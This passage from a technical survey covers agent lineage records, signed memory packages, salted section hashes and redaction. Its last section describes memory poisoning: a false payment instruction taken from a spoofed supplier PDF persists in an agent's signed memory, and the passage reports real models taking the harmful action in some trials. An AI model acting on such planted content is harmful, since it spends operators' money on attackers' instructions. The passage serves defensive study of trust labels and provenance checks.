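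The prototype, which used a mock version of Bitcoin, accepted valid proofs and rejected the malformed and hostile ones that Ahmed tried. The software could use the result to decide whether to admit an agent. Proof size and checking time grew predictably with the number of generations. The tests support the scheme's logic, but they can't show how anchoring would perform in practice because a mock blockchain has no real fees, delays or reorganised blocks.

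The scheme uses only the parent's signature, so it falls in the first row of the table above. The lack of a child's signature matters less here, because a child that presents its certificate to join has shown that it accepts the relationship. Clones are a bigger problem, since a clone with the child's private key can also use the child's certificate.

### Ancestry in a Git repository

Genesis, the tool that creates descendants in *Code Is the Body*, takes a different approach and writes the parent's details into the child's own code repository. It uses Git, the version-control system in which each saved version, or commit, has an identifier computed as a hash of its contents and history. Zhao and Zhao give six steps:

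1. Genesis checks that the ancestor's repository has no unsaved changes, notes the full identifier of its current commit, and works out which files and software dependencies belong to the agent.
2. It copies those files and replaces the ancestor's name where it occurs.
3. It writes the child's name, mission, generation and direct parent, including the parent's commit.
4. It sets up a separate repository for the child.
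5. It runs the tests that the child inherited and stops if any of them fail.
6. It makes the child's first commit, called the birth commit, and then records that commit's identifier in another commit.

The extra commit at the end is there because a commit can't contain its own hash.

This record is more informative than a bare `startState` hash to someone who can read both repositories, because they can open the parent's commit and compare the files, allowing for the changed names. But it is weak proof of who approved the child. The procedure doesn't require a signature from either side, and anyone who can rewrite the child's repository can name a different parent. The code of Zhao and Zhao's reference agent, Enoch, is also public, so anyone can create a descendant that correctly names Enoch's commit as its source without asking Enoch's owners.

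As evidence that the mechanism works, Zhao and Zhao report that all 29 Genesis tests passed, including a descent through two generations, and that Genesis created a working descendant from the published version of Enoch. Enoch itself descends from three earlier agents called Lucy, Adam and Seth. Outsiders have to take the developers' word for this ancestry because the three agents' repositories are private and the lineage predates the current format for recording parents.

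### Forks that nobody declares

These records cover only forks that somebody chose to declare. If an employee of the wholesaler copies A's folder to a memory stick, A's files don't change, A's log gains no entry, and every existing signature still verifies. A valid record for B therefore shows that somebody declared B, but not how many other copies exist. Copying an agent is also very easy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying themselves, puts the text files that define an OpenClaw agent at around 50 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs.

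The supplier can keep out a copy with a new key by refusing any agent without a lineage record. This also keeps out honest agents that have no record, and it doesn't stop a copy with A's own key, which still passes as A.

Liu and Yu include a signed limit on the number of children. The verifier counts the children it sees under each parent and rejects any above the limit. Because the limit applies only to records, it catches a parent that declares too many children but misses copies that never present a record of their own.

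A log of actions would catch more. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) uses "lineage" to mean the history of what agents have done. In its design, an agent signs every action and adds it to a Merkle tree, and whoever receives a request checks that the log contains the earlier actions behind it. If the supplier accepted only orders recorded in such a log, a copy using A's key would have to record its orders there, and the wholesaler could spot those it didn't recognise. A copy that only answered a competitor's questions about A's suppliers would still go unnoticed.

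### How the Agent Record draft makes rewriting visible

The Agent Record draft applies the transparency logs used for web certificates to individual agents. Each agent has its own log at a registry, which the draft does not treat as a trusted party. The draft doesn't define an event for forks. A could instead declare B its successor in an attestation, the draft's term for a signed claim about another agent, and B could publish one in return. The log works as follows:

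1. A signs a text containing its name and public key, and the registry enters this in A's log. Later key changes and revocations go into the log as well.
2. The registry adds each new event with the hash of the one before it. For an attestation, the event contains a hash of the signed claim.
3. At regular intervals, the registry signs and dates a checkpoint of the log, called a tree head. The existing registry does this every five minutes.
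4. A witness, which somebody other than the registry runs, checks that the new tree head extends the last one it saw. It then signs the tree head too and publishes its signature where the registry can't write.

Suppose that in October the wholesaler wants to remove its June declaration about B, and the registry agrees to help. A tree without the declaration can't extend the summer's tree heads, so an honest witness refuses to sign, and its published refusal counts as evidence against the registry. Backdating fails too. If the wholesaler writes a declaration in October and dates it June, the earliest tree head that covers it is from October. But the log establishes only the latest time somebody could have written a statement. A genuine June record first submitted in October looks just like a forged one, so operators should log a fork when they make it.

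If the registry and all its witnesses colluded, they could build a new log from scratch and sign it, and a supplier that had never seen an older tree head would have nothing to compare it with. The IETF draft therefore goes too far in claiming that failed Merkle proofs would expose a rewrite even if every witness colluded. An honest witness seeing a log for the first time also has nothing to compare it with, so the draft doesn't count that witness's signature as confirmation until the witness has an earlier tree head to check against. This rule, like several others, came from a fault that reviewers found in the software.

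A verifier reports one of four results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | All proofs pass, and a witness whose key the verifier already had confirms that the log extends an earlier version |
| Consistent, unwitnessed | All proofs pass with a registry key that the verifier already had, but the times are the registry's word alone |
| Unanchored | All proofs pass, but every key came from the file under test |
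| Diverged | A proof fails, a key doesn't match, or a witness has refused or contradicted the tree head |

For each key, the registry must also publish a custody disclosure stating the type of holder: the agent itself, its platform, a special hardware module, or a group in which several members must sign. This matters to the question of who "A" is, because if the platform holds A's key, an attestation from A shows only that somebody with access to the platform's keys signed it. But the disclosure is only a declaration, and the draft offers no way to verify it.

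Several things can still go wrong without anybody noticing. Like any log operator, the registry can show different versions of the log to different outsiders, who won't find out until they compare tree heads. It can also refuse to enter an event. The draft recommends that registries sign a receipt when they accept an event, which A could publish if the event never appeared in the log. If the registry refused the event outright, A would have no receipt to publish. The log also contains only what people submit, so it has no record of the employee with the memory stick.

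The developers report that their registry serves more than 600 agents. Nobody outside the project has yet built a verifier from the text alone, which is the project's own test for a first stable version. A serious arithmetic fault also caused the reference program to accept forged proofs for logs with more than about 4.3 billion entries. No agent's real log will get that long, but a forger can write any size into a fake one. The developers have fixed the fault, but it suggests that the software needs more outside review before anybody relies on its results in a dispute.

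### Two parents

Suppose the wholesaler and the haulage company build a joint agent, D, from A's code and C's memory. The minimal record has room for only one parent. If A and C each sign a separate record for D, both records are true, but a supplier checking for conflicts will mistake them for one. Whoever presents D could also hide one parent by showing only the record that suits them.

A single record naming both parents would solve most of this. It would list what came from each, with separate hashes for the code and the memory, and A, C and D would all sign it. D's operator then couldn't remove C without invalidating all three signatures, but could still leave C out from the start, and an outsider would have no reason to suspect it.

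No implementation has tested a lineage record with several parents. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes combining several parents with explicit provenance, but it is a position paper without an implementation. Liu and Yu include a "composite" event, and their records form a graph in which an agent could in principle have several parents. But they did not audit whether such events make sense, and the text that a parent and child sign contains the hash of only one parent's record. Their count of ancestors would also need rethinking. If agent D is the child of a first-generation agent A and a third-generation agent C, it is either second- or fourth-generation, depending on which line the supplier follows.

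### A parent that denies its child

Suppose B places a ruinous order with the supplier, and the wholesaler says B has nothing to do with A. The supplier can't disprove this if A's key never signed a record for B. Even if B's files match A's line by line, someone could have stolen them.

If A's signature is on the record, the wholesaler has to explain it, most obviously by claiming that somebody stole the key. If the record first appeared in A's public log after the wholesaler revoked A's key, the supplier had no good reason to accept it. If it had been there for four months before the wholesaler complained, the theft claim is harder to believe, though no signature can disprove it. The custody disclosure also matters, because extracting a key from a hardware module is much harder than copying one from a shared folder.

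The IETF draft lets the wholesaler add a dispute or a retraction to the log. Either must identify the claim and give the condition under which the wholesaler would withdraw its objection. The wholesaler can stop vouching for B from October on, but the original attestation stays in the log, so the supplier can see that the holder of A's key declared B a successor in June and denied it in October.

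A genuine parent may also refuse to sign. If a departing manager takes a copy of A to a new company, with or without permission, the wholesaler has little reason to acknowledge it. Under a rule that requires both signatures, the copy can't get a valid record, however faithful it is. The rule protects A from false claims of descent, but it also lets the wholesaler disown a real fork if it hasn't yet signed anything.

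## Hashed package sections and what was inherited

When A hands its delivery notes to C, a signed lineage record can name both agents and include a hash of the notes. That hash is useful to C's operator only if both companies agree on what goes into the file and how to write it. *Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026), a preprint by one researcher at Microsoft, proposes a format for such memory packages and includes about 2,500 lines of Python.

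### Entries, links and the root signature

The format sorts an agent's memory into five components:

| Component | What it holds | An entry A might have |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Dated events and observations | Lund's lorry arrived on 5 May |
| Semantic | Facts, each with a confidence score | Lund delivers on Tuesdays (0.92) |
| Procedural | Skills and routines | How to book the loading bay |
| Working | Current goals and unfinished steps | Waiting for Lund to confirm Friday's pallets |
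| Identity | Persona, preferences and policies | Write to suppliers in Swedish |

Every entry has an identifier, which is a hash of everything else in the entry. Ravindran computes it with BLAKE3, a faster alternative to SHA-256. An entry also lists the identifiers of its parents, which here means the earlier entries it came from rather than earlier agents. Suppose A noticed that Lund's lorry came on two Tuesdays in a row and drew a conclusion:

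```
e1  "Lund's lorry arrived on 5 May"     parents: none
e2  "Lund's lorry arrived on 12 May"    parents: none
s1  "Lund delivers on Tuesdays"         parents: hash(e1), hash(e2)
```

The entry s1 is derived memory, and anyone with the package can trace it to the two observations. If somebody changes the date in e1, e1's hash no longer matches the one in s1. To make the hashes match again, they would have to update s1 and then everything derived from it.

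When C's software receives a package, it verifies it in three phases:

1. It recomputes the identifier of every entry.
2. It checks the links. Every parent that an entry lists must be in the package, no entry may be its own ancestor, and at least one entry must have no parents.
3. It hashes all five components together to get the root hash, and checks the operator's signature on that hash.

A forger can pass the first two phases by recomputing every identifier and link, which takes milliseconds. To pass the third, the forger needs the wholesaler's private key, provided that C's operator got the public key from somewhere other than the package.

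Ravindran altered single fields in 1,000 trials and parent links in another 500, and the checks caught every change. Any correct use of a hash function should give this result, so the trials test for programming errors. They provide little evidence about whether the checks would catch an attacker who recomputes the hashes.

### Fields outside the signature

The paper gives the root hash as `BLAKE3(canonical_json(components))`. In its sample file, the name of the source agent and the creation time of the package are next to `components` rather than inside it:

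```
{
  "created_at": "...",
  "source_agent": {"name": "...", "model_family": "...", "runtime": "..."},
  "root_hash": "...",
  "signature": "...",
  "components": { ... }
}
```

As the paper describes it, the signature covers neither field. The wholesaler runs both A and B, and the format uses the operator's key, so the wholesaler might sign both agents' packages with the same key. Anyone who got B's package could then change the name to A's, and all three phases would still pass. C would plan its collections around the new branch's delivery days. Someone could also change the date on a March package to September. Each entry's date is inside `components`, so C's operator might notice that the newest entry is from March, but that could also mean that A had learned nothing since.

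The paper's pseudocode and prose give the same formula, so this is unlikely to be an error in the pseudocode. The Python library could still sign more than the paper describes, and anyone who plans to rely on it should check the code. Ravindran's tamper trials would not have exposed the problem, because they changed entries but not the package's own name and date.

Other developers have fixed a similar gap. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agent runs that exports evidence bundles for auditors. In early versions, the signatures covered the evidence but not the accompanying files, so someone could have rewritten the auditor's instructions for verifying the bundle. The current version signs every file and the manifest fields, and it reports older bundles as "signed content only". *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes rules for multi-file releases that require the signature to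 cover every manifest field that determines authority, relations or versions.

Some prototypes have no signature. *The Agent Succession Protocol*, a June 2026 post by the developer Mike W, describes a service that hashes the whole package and writes the hash to the Bitcoin Cash blockchain. When a successor accepts the package, the service computes a lineage hash from the predecessor's identifier, the package hash and the successor's identifier. The first handover passed on 75 memories and one goal. Mike W points out that anyone can recompute the lineage hash without trusting the service. But someone could also compute one for a handover that never happened, so outsiders still depend on the service to have checked who prepared the package.

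### One hash for everything

Suppose the wholesaler signed a package of A's entire memory in June, as a backup, and in September wants to give C only the facts about deliveries. Like a single hash of a whole folder, the root hash can't be checked from only part of the contents, so C's operator needs all five components to check those facts against the June signature. The wholesaler can sign a new, smaller package, but C's operator then can't tell whether it matches what the wholesaler signed in June. If C later wants to pass some of the notes to a subcontractor, it can't sign as the wholesaler, so it must hand over the whole package or ask the wholesaler for another signature.

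Ravindran's library has a partial-export function that extracts the chosen entries and all their ancestors. The extract passes the first two phases because its hashes and links are consistent, but it fails the third.

Including the ancestors also makes it harder to withhold information. To give C the fact that Lund delivers on Tuesdays, the wholesaler has to include the two observations behind it. That is harmless here, but if A had learned the delivery day from an email that also listed Lund's prices, C would get the email too.

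### A manifest for C's package

A signed list of section hashes solves both problems. *Capsule*, a format first proposed in *ERC-8269*, is close to this. An ERC is a proposed convention for the Ethereum blockchain, although the developer has since moved *Capsule* to a separate specification that doesn't depend on any blockchain. It stores encrypted sections and a manifest with a Merkle root over their hashes, which the owner signs. For a package with only a few sections, a plain list works just as well. The wholesaler's manifest might look like this:

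```
{
  "canonicalForm": "RFC 8785",
  "hash": "SHA-256",
  "source": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a",
  "recipient": "did:web:haulier.example:agents:c",
  "created": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z",
  "sections": {
    "deliveries": "5e0c...",
    "discounts":  "b97a...",
    "contacts":   "20f4...",
    "disputes":   "e81d..."
  },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The signature covers every field except itself. The wholesaler sends C the manifest, the deliveries section, and a random value called a salt that it used in hashing the section. C's operator then does the following:

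1. It checks the wholesaler's signature on the manifest.
2. It checks that the manifest names A as the source and C as the recipient.
3. It joins the salt to the deliveries section, hashes the result and compares it with the value in the manifest.

If everything matches, somebody with the wholesaler's key signed a manifest that attributes exactly this section to A. Nobody can relabel the package as B's or change its date without invalidating the signature. C's operator also learns that there are three other sections, but it can't read them. A section name such as "disputes" still hints at the contents, which may interest a haulage company, so the wholesaler might prefer to number the sections instead.

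The wholesaler can disclose another section later by sending it with its salt. C's operator checks the section against the manifest it already has, so the wholesaler can't rewrite the section in the meantime. C can also pass the deliveries section, its salt and the manifest to a subcontractor, who can run the same check without asking the wholesaler.

The same approach would suit much larger packages. Ravindran measured a package with 127 entries at 89 kilobytes. A separate 32-byte hash for each entry would take up about 4 kilobytes and let each entry have its own proof.

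A sender who wants to withhold a section has to leave it out of the file. *Beyond the Document* (2026) makes this point about packages that recipients query through a language model. Telling the model not to reveal the section doesn't help if the recipient can open the file and read it.

### Why each section needs its own salt

Anyone who has the unsalted hash of a short, predictable section can try to guess its contents, as with the note about Lund's delivery day. If the discounts section is the single line "Lund discount: 12%", C's operator could find the discount in at most 101 attempts by hashing the line with each whole number from 0 to 100.

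The wholesaler therefore generates 32 random bytes for each section and puts them in front of the content before hashing:

```
section hash = SHA-256(salt || section)
```

C's operator would now also need the salt to test a guess, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. The wholesaler sends only the salt for the section it discloses. If all four sections shared one salt, C's operator would receive it with the deliveries section and could guess the discount again. The salt also needs a fixed length. Otherwise, somebody could move the boundary between the salt and the section, presenting the last few bytes of the salt as the start of the section without changing the hash.

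Portable Agent Memory doesn't describe salts for its entry identifiers. The timestamps and scores in an entry make guessing only slightly harder. If C's operator knows that A noted a delivery on one of seven days, but doesn't know the second at which A wrote the entry, it has to try 7 × 86,400 = 604,800 combinations, which a laptop can still do quickly.

A salt protects the content only while the salt remains secret. This matters more when the hashes are on a blockchain, because nobody can remove them if the salt leaks. *ERC-8350*, a draft for recording the history of an agent's memory on Ethereum, uses salted hashes but includes an open question for reviewers about whether guessable content should be encrypted as well.

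### Redaction changes the hash

Suppose one of the delivery notes contains a driver's mobile number, and the wholesaler replaces it with "[number removed]" before sending the section to C. The section's hash changes, so C's check fails. The wholesaler can sign a new manifest for the edited section, but C's operator then has to trust the wholesaler that nothing else changed. If the wholesaler had hashed each note separately, it could have left out that note and kept the original signature.

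In Portable Agent Memory, the same change also affects every entry derived from the changed one. Ravindran states that redacted entries keep their position in the graph, with a marker replacing their content. But if the wholesaler redacts e1 and keeps its old identifier, the first verification phase fails. If it computes a new identifier, s1 still refers to the old one, so the second phase fails. The wholesaler would have to update s1 and everything derived from it, then sign the package again. The paper doesn't explain how its redaction avoids this.

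One solution is to store the content separately. The entry would contain a salted hash of its content, and its identifier would be a hash of the entry without the content. The wholesaler could then remove the content and its salt without changing any identifiers or links. C's operator could see that something was missing and where it had been. This only hides the content from C, and copies elsewhere would survive.

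### Agreeing on the exact bytes

All of these checks fail if the two companies' programs hash slightly different bytes. *Portable Agent Memory* calls for "canonical JSON" without naming the rules. *ERC-8269* at first used a simple rule of sorting the field names and removing the spaces. But Python writes a confidence score of 1.0 as `1.0`, while JavaScript writes it as `1`, so the two languages would produce different identifiers for the same entry. *ERC-8269* later switched to RFC 8785, which specifies how to write numbers.

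Readers also need to know what to hash. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) reports experiments whose files the researchers hashed and registered in advance. For most of the studies, the published value for the completed run is the hash of the manifest file. For two studies, it is instead the hash of the text formed by joining the entries in the manifest's hash column. Both values are correct, but a reader who compared one with the other would suspect tampering.

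Cleaning up text before hashing it can hide real changes. Portable AI Memory's *Integrity Verification* describes a separate format, with a confusingly similar name, that converts each memory to lower case and collapses repeated spaces before hashing it. If A's notes give the gate code at Lund's warehouse as "aB7", somebody can change it to "Ab7" without changing the hash. A signature over the original file would catch the change, but Portable AI Memory's *Reference Implementation* lists signing as planned and not yet available.

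Saidi (2026), in *MutMem V2*, specifies the bytes much more strictly. MutMem is a protocol for proving what a memory system did, and the version from September 2026 lets an outsider check the evidence without access to the system's database. Its formula for hashing one piece of evidence is roughly this:

```
SHA-256(label || length(kind) || kind || length(schema) || schema || length(body) || body)
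```

The label identifies the protocol and the hash's purpose, so nobody can pass off the hash of one object as the hash of a whole bundle. Putting the lengths in front distinguishes inputs that would otherwise join into the same bytes, such as "ab" with "c" and "a" with "bc".

A MutMem bundle documents one retrieval from memory. It has 13 objects that describe the request, the identities and permissions involved, and the system's decisions, plus five objects for each memory returned. A bundle for three memories must so contain 13 + 5 × 3 = 28 objects, in a fixed order. Removing one object makes the count wrong. If someone removes a memory with all five of its objects and lowers the count to match, the bundle's hash changes and no longer matches the signed receipt. The bundle also contains a fingerprint of the master key, but Saidi requires verifiers to get the expected fingerprint from elsewhere.

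Saidi published test vectors, which are sample inputs paired with the results a correct program should give. Two verifiers, one for Node and one in Python, reached the expected verdict for the expected reason in all 72 cases. Matching the reason is a stricter test than matching the verdict alone, because two programs can both reject a bad file while disagreeing about the rules. The verifiers share no code, but both come from the same project, and Saidi states that no outside team has repeated the experiments on the memory system itself. MacPaw's *Memory Belongs to the User* similarly has Python and Swift programs that produce identical bytes, but MacPaw acknowledges that nobody else has implemented the format.

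MutMem also covers changes to memory. The system adjusts a memory's weight in response to outcomes, and the evidence must show an authorised change, a signed result that left the weight unchanged, or an observation that could not change it. If C inherited a note with an unusually high weight, C's operator could use this evidence to find out which outcomes had raised the weight.

### A public history of memory versions

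A MutMem bundle gives a lot of detail about a single retrieval. *ERC-8350* does almost the opposite, recording the order of every update to a memory and nothing readable about what is in it. For each update, a program on the blockchain receives a number, the current state of the history as a hash, and salted hashes of the change and, optionally, of the reasons for it. It accepts the update only if these two conditions hold:

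```
sequence      == currentSequence + 1
prevStateRoot == currentStateRoot
```

The program then computes the next state itself from the previous state and the update. If A's history has reached update 412, the next must be 413 and must build on the state 412 produced. The wholesaler can't go back to update 400 and continue differently from there, as it could with its own files.

The wholesaler's manifest for C could name the latest update to A's memory at the time of export. C's operator could then see on the blockchain whether A's memory had changed since, and ask for a newer export. The operator could not use the registry alone to check that the deliveries section came from that version, because the registry contains no hashes of sections. The wholesaler would have to include a hash of the section in the material it commits to with each update.

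The draft suits forks less well, because each history is a single line and branching is out of scope. B would need its own history, starting at update 1 from an empty state, although B started with a copy of A's memory. The wholesaler could refer to A's state among the reasons for B's first update. In the discussion of the draft, its developer suggested letting a history start from a declared state, with a public flag marking everything earlier as unverified. The suggestion was for agents that keep a private history before registering it, but it would suit forks too.

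The project runs on an Ethereum test network, and by August 2026 it was waiting for one more editor's review before formally becoming a draft. One outside reviewer recomputed all five updates then on the network and found that the program had followed its rules. The reviewer also pointed out that a registry could pass every published test and still allow a rollback if its owner could replace the program, which the draft now forbids. Nobody had yet tested a change of signing key on the live network, and both full implementations came from the project itself.

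The registry also doesn't keep the data, and *ERC-8350* doesn't guarantee that hashed content will stay available. A signed statement behind the fifth update soon disappeared from the public servers that had hosted it, and it can still be checked only because the project had saved a copy.

### Whether the export was complete

A valid package shows that C received what the wholesaler signed, but not whether the wholesaler left out an important note. In Ravindran's format, the export tool can filter by component, date or tag before signing. The sample file has no field for recording which filter the exporter used, so a filtered export looks like a full one.

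The check on parent links detects missing parents but not missing children. The package fails the check if the wholesaler includes "Lund delivers on Tuesdays" without the observations behind it. But suppose that in August A learned that Lund had moved to Thursdays, and stored this as a new entry, s2, with s1 as its parent. The wholesaler can leave out s2 and the package will still pass, because no other entry refers to s2. Corrections usually come later than the entries they correct, so they are among the easiest entries to omit without detection.

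Mistakes made before signing get through in the same way. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested signed lists of requirements that agents handed to one another. The check rejected all 171 lists altered after signing but accepted all 129 lists that already contained an error when they were signed. The researchers then replaced the shared secret key with a separate key pair for each agent, which shows who signed, but all 129 faulty lists still passed.

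The four section hashes in the wholesaler's manifest help a little, because C's operator can see that the wholesaler withheld three sections. The wholesaler could also sign a statement that the manifest lists everything A had stored. The statement wouldn't prove the list was complete, but the haulage company could cite it if a fifth section turned up in a dispute.

Stronger evidence must predate the export, when the wholesaler didn't yet know what it would want to leave out. An IETF draft on provenance uses a "memory chain root", a hash that commits to the state of a memory up to a numbered point. If the wholesaler had published such a root after every change, and C was supposed to receive everything up to a given number, C's operator could recompute the root and detect a missing entry. For a partial export, C's operator could check only that each note it received belongs to the recorded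 history. Even a full export would omit anything that A kept outside the recorded memory, such as a second set of notes.

A package hash also doesn't show how A got its memory. Somebody could write a year of delivery notes in an afternoon and hash them. In *Infrastructure for Valuable, Tradable, and Verifiable Agent Memory*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose linking memory to verifiable evidence of the computation that produced it, so that buyers can check that an agent did the work.

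### Whether C loaded the package

Ravindran ran a pilot to test how well an agent does with memory imported from an agent on another model. The transfer continuity score is the receiving agent's success rate after the import divided by the source agent's success rate before it, so 1.0 means the receiving agent did as well as the source agent.

| Transfer | Coding | Questions | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
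| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| No memory | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The scores with memory run from 0.81 to 0.92, although the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 0.83. There were only 50 tasks: 15 coding tasks, 20 questions and 15 planning tasks. If each task was scored pass or fail, one task would change a score by at least 0.05, more than any difference between the three pairs in the same column. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Ravindran calls the results directional and plans a larger trial.

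The pilot unsurprisingly shows that agents do much better with relevant notes than without them. It didn't compare the package with the same notes in a plain text file, so it provides little evidence about whether this format is a good way to pass them on.

Even after a successful import, the agent may receive only part of the package. Once the package is verified, Ravindran's software ranks the entries by relevance to the current task. To fit the model's limits, it keeps the most relevant entries in full, summarises others and drops the rest. In a test with 30 questions, a budget of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process) had room for 42 entries in full. With the same package and signature but a quarter of that budget, the model received 12 entries in full and 15 summaries, and the similarity between its answers and the source agent's fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

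An IETF draft on agent memory also treats the text given to a model as a temporary selection, which the software may shorten, reorder or discard. C's operator could verify A's package and never load it, or load the deliveries section on Monday and leave it out on Tuesday. To show what C used, its software would have to sign a separate record each time it loaded an entry. Without those records, if C sends a lorry to Lund on the wrong day, the wholesaler can prove that it sent a note with the right day, but not that C had read it.

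## Authentic memory that is false or harmful

Suppose one of the delivery notes C receives reads "Lund charges an unloading fee, payable in advance to account 4471". The section hash matches the manifest and the wholesaler's signature verifies. But Lund charges no such fee. A took the claim from a PDF on a website that imitated Lund's, and the account belongs to a stranger. If C pays, the haulage company loses the money even though all its checks worked.

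| Property | Meaning | The note on the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the note since the wholesaler signed it | Holds |
| Authenticity | The note comes from the named source | Holds |
| Truth | The note matches the facts | Fails |
| Safety | C can act on the note without causing harm | Fails |

Hashes and signatures can support only integrity and authenticity. *MutMem* (2026), an earlier paper on the protocol that Saidi later extended, states that cryptography can't establish truth, because someone can correctly sign a false claim and a correct claim can become obsolete. "Lund delivers on Tuesdays" was true when A wrote it and stopped being true when Lund moved to Thursdays. W3C's established standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), likewise warns that a credential can pass verification even if its claims are false.

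Whether a note is true is also a separate question from whether it is safe. The gate code in A's notes may be correct, but C would cause trouble by printing it on a sheet for every subcontractor. A wrong note about the colour of Lund's gate is unlikely to hurt anyone. Safety depends partly on what C does with a note. If a dispatcher asks what A's notes contain, C could mention the unloading fee and do little harm, but paying the fee could do more.

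### Summaries of documents that nobody vouched for

A usually stores summaries and extracted facts instead of the exact text it reads, and its software signs them as A's own. The signature is accurate, because A did write the summary, but the summary may rest on an outside document that nobody at the wholesaler has vouched for. To C's operator, the note on the fee looks like any other note by A.

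Parent links between entries are of limited help because software can check that a parent exists but not that it supports the entry. The sample file in Ravindran's Portable Agent Memory unintentionally shows this problem. It records a company's revenue as $4.2 billion with a confidence of 0.92, and the only parent of that fact is an event in which a user asked for a financial summary. The link is well formed, but the user's request isn't evidence for the figure, and the file doesn't show where the agent found it.

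C's operator also can't find the PDF's influence by searching A's notes for sentences from the PDF. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods for agents, stresses that unsafe influence can survive rewording and reuse in memory.

Several designs therefore give each memory a trust label and pass it on to whatever the agent derives from that memory. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the software assigns the label when it stores a memory, based on the channel the memory came through. User input gets a higher label than a web page or a message from another agent. A writer can choose a lower label than its own but never a higher one. Such labels are practical because nobody has to judge whether the memory is true, but this also means that a user's mistake gets a higher label than an accurate web page.

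*ClawMMU* (2026) gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs. If A combines the wholesaler's own records with the PDF, the summary ranks no higher than the PDF. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) follows a similar rule and adds that the platform must set the labels, so the model that writes a summary can't raise its authority. If a trusted tool reads an outside web page, its output still inherits the page's label.

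The drawback is that low labels spread. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of a session containing a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from the web. A single label for the whole session would have to be both "untrusted" and "secret", which would make most of its contents unusable, so the design labels each item separately. But a summary of all three items still mixes them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that models can lose labels when they paraphrase and combine inputs, while distrusting all derived content could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

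### MemLineage's entries and trust levels

In *MemLineage*, a May preprint with a Python implementation, Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to reduce this cost by estimating how much each source contributed. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) had already described a system that saves its labels at the end of one session and reloads them in the next, but Ouyang and Hou point out that someone with access to that system's memory could relabel an entry. MemLineage signs its labels, so changing one invalidates the signature.

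Each entry has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the entry |
| Content | The memory itself |
| Writer | The user, an agent, a tool or an external source |
| Source hash | SHA-256 of the data that the entry came from |
| Context hash | SHA-256 of the model's prompt at the time of writing |
| Trust | A level from 0 to 3 |
| Parents | The identifiers of the entries behind this one |
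| Weights | For each parent, a number from 0 to 1 for its estimated influence |
| Time and nonce | The time of writing and 16 random bytes |
| Signature | The writer's Ed25519 signature on all the other fields |

The software also adds each entry to a Merkle log. The trust levels are 0 for Trusted, 1 for Derived-Trusted, 2 for Derived-Untrusted and 3 for External, so a higher number means less trust. What the user types is Trusted. Web pages, other people's documents and messages from an agent on a host that the operator doesn't control are External, so C would label everything from A as External.

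### How distrust passes to derived entries

When an agent writes a new entry c, MemLineage computes its trust level from those of its parents p:

```
trust(c) = max over all parents p of  [w(p,c) > τ] × trust(p)
```

Here w(p,c) is the weight of the link from p to c, and τ is a threshold the operator sets. The bracket is 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The entry gets the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough to count.

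Suppose A's note on the fee has two parents: the PDF, at level 3 with a weight of 0.8, and the wholesaler's own supplier list, at level 0 with a weight of 0.4. If the threshold τ is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. If A later summarises the note and the weight of that link is also above τ, the summary gets level 3 too. Ouyang and Hou prove by induction that distrust persists along any chain whose links are all above the threshold.

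Raising the threshold τ makes the labeling less strict, which an operator might not expect. At 0.9, neither parent would count as strong, and an entry with no strong parent gets level 0, Trusted. The note on the fee would then have the same label as something the wholesaler had typed in.

The formula always copies a parent's level, so if the original sources are all at level 0 or 3, it can produce only 0 or 3. Levels 1 and 2 must come from another part of the software. This makes little difference in practice, because the software treats levels 2 and 3 alike when deciding whether to allow an action.

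### The check before sensitive actions

When the agent retrieves memories, MemLineage checks each one's signature and log entry, and drops any memory that fails either check. It then puts the rest into the prompt between markers that show their trust levels. Memories with a low trust level stay available, so C can still read A's notes and answer questions about them.

The software applies the stricter check when the model proposes a sensitive action, such as making a payment, sending an email, writing a file or running code. It reads the markers itself instead of asking the model which memories it used, and applies rules to each parameter of the action. For a payment, the haulage company could require the account number to come from a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user. A note from A could then appear in the prompt without being able to authorise the recipient.

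If a parameter has no authorised source, the software can refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memories and let the model try again, depending on how the operator has configured it. The software can also repair the action by replacing only that parameter. For instance, if C proposed to pay a genuine bill from Lund into account 4471, the software would replace 4471 with the account number on the bill.

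This would stop C from paying the false fee even if nobody discovered that the note was false. It would also stop C from using a correct account number from A's notes until someone at the haulage company confirmed it.

### Test results and costs

Ouyang and Hou ran their main evaluation with scripts instead of a language model so that every run would give the same result. In each of the three workloads, untrusted content enters an agent's memory and later leads to a harmful action. All three attacks succeeded without a defence. MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries lacked a recognised signature.

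Repeating the scripts 1,000 times produced identical files. Like the tamper tests on memory packages, the scripts don't show how often a real model would be fooled or how well the software would estimate the weights.

A smaller test used real models. In one session the model summarised an outside document into memory, and in a later session it retrieved only the summary. GPT-5.3-codex then took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. For GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 2 of 10 and none of 10, while GPT-5.2 never took the action under any defence. These results suggest that MemLineage helps, but there are too few trials to estimate the size of the effect well. Even for GPT-5.3-codex, the 95% intervals overlap, since the one with MemLineage runs up to 16% and the one without it starts at 11%.

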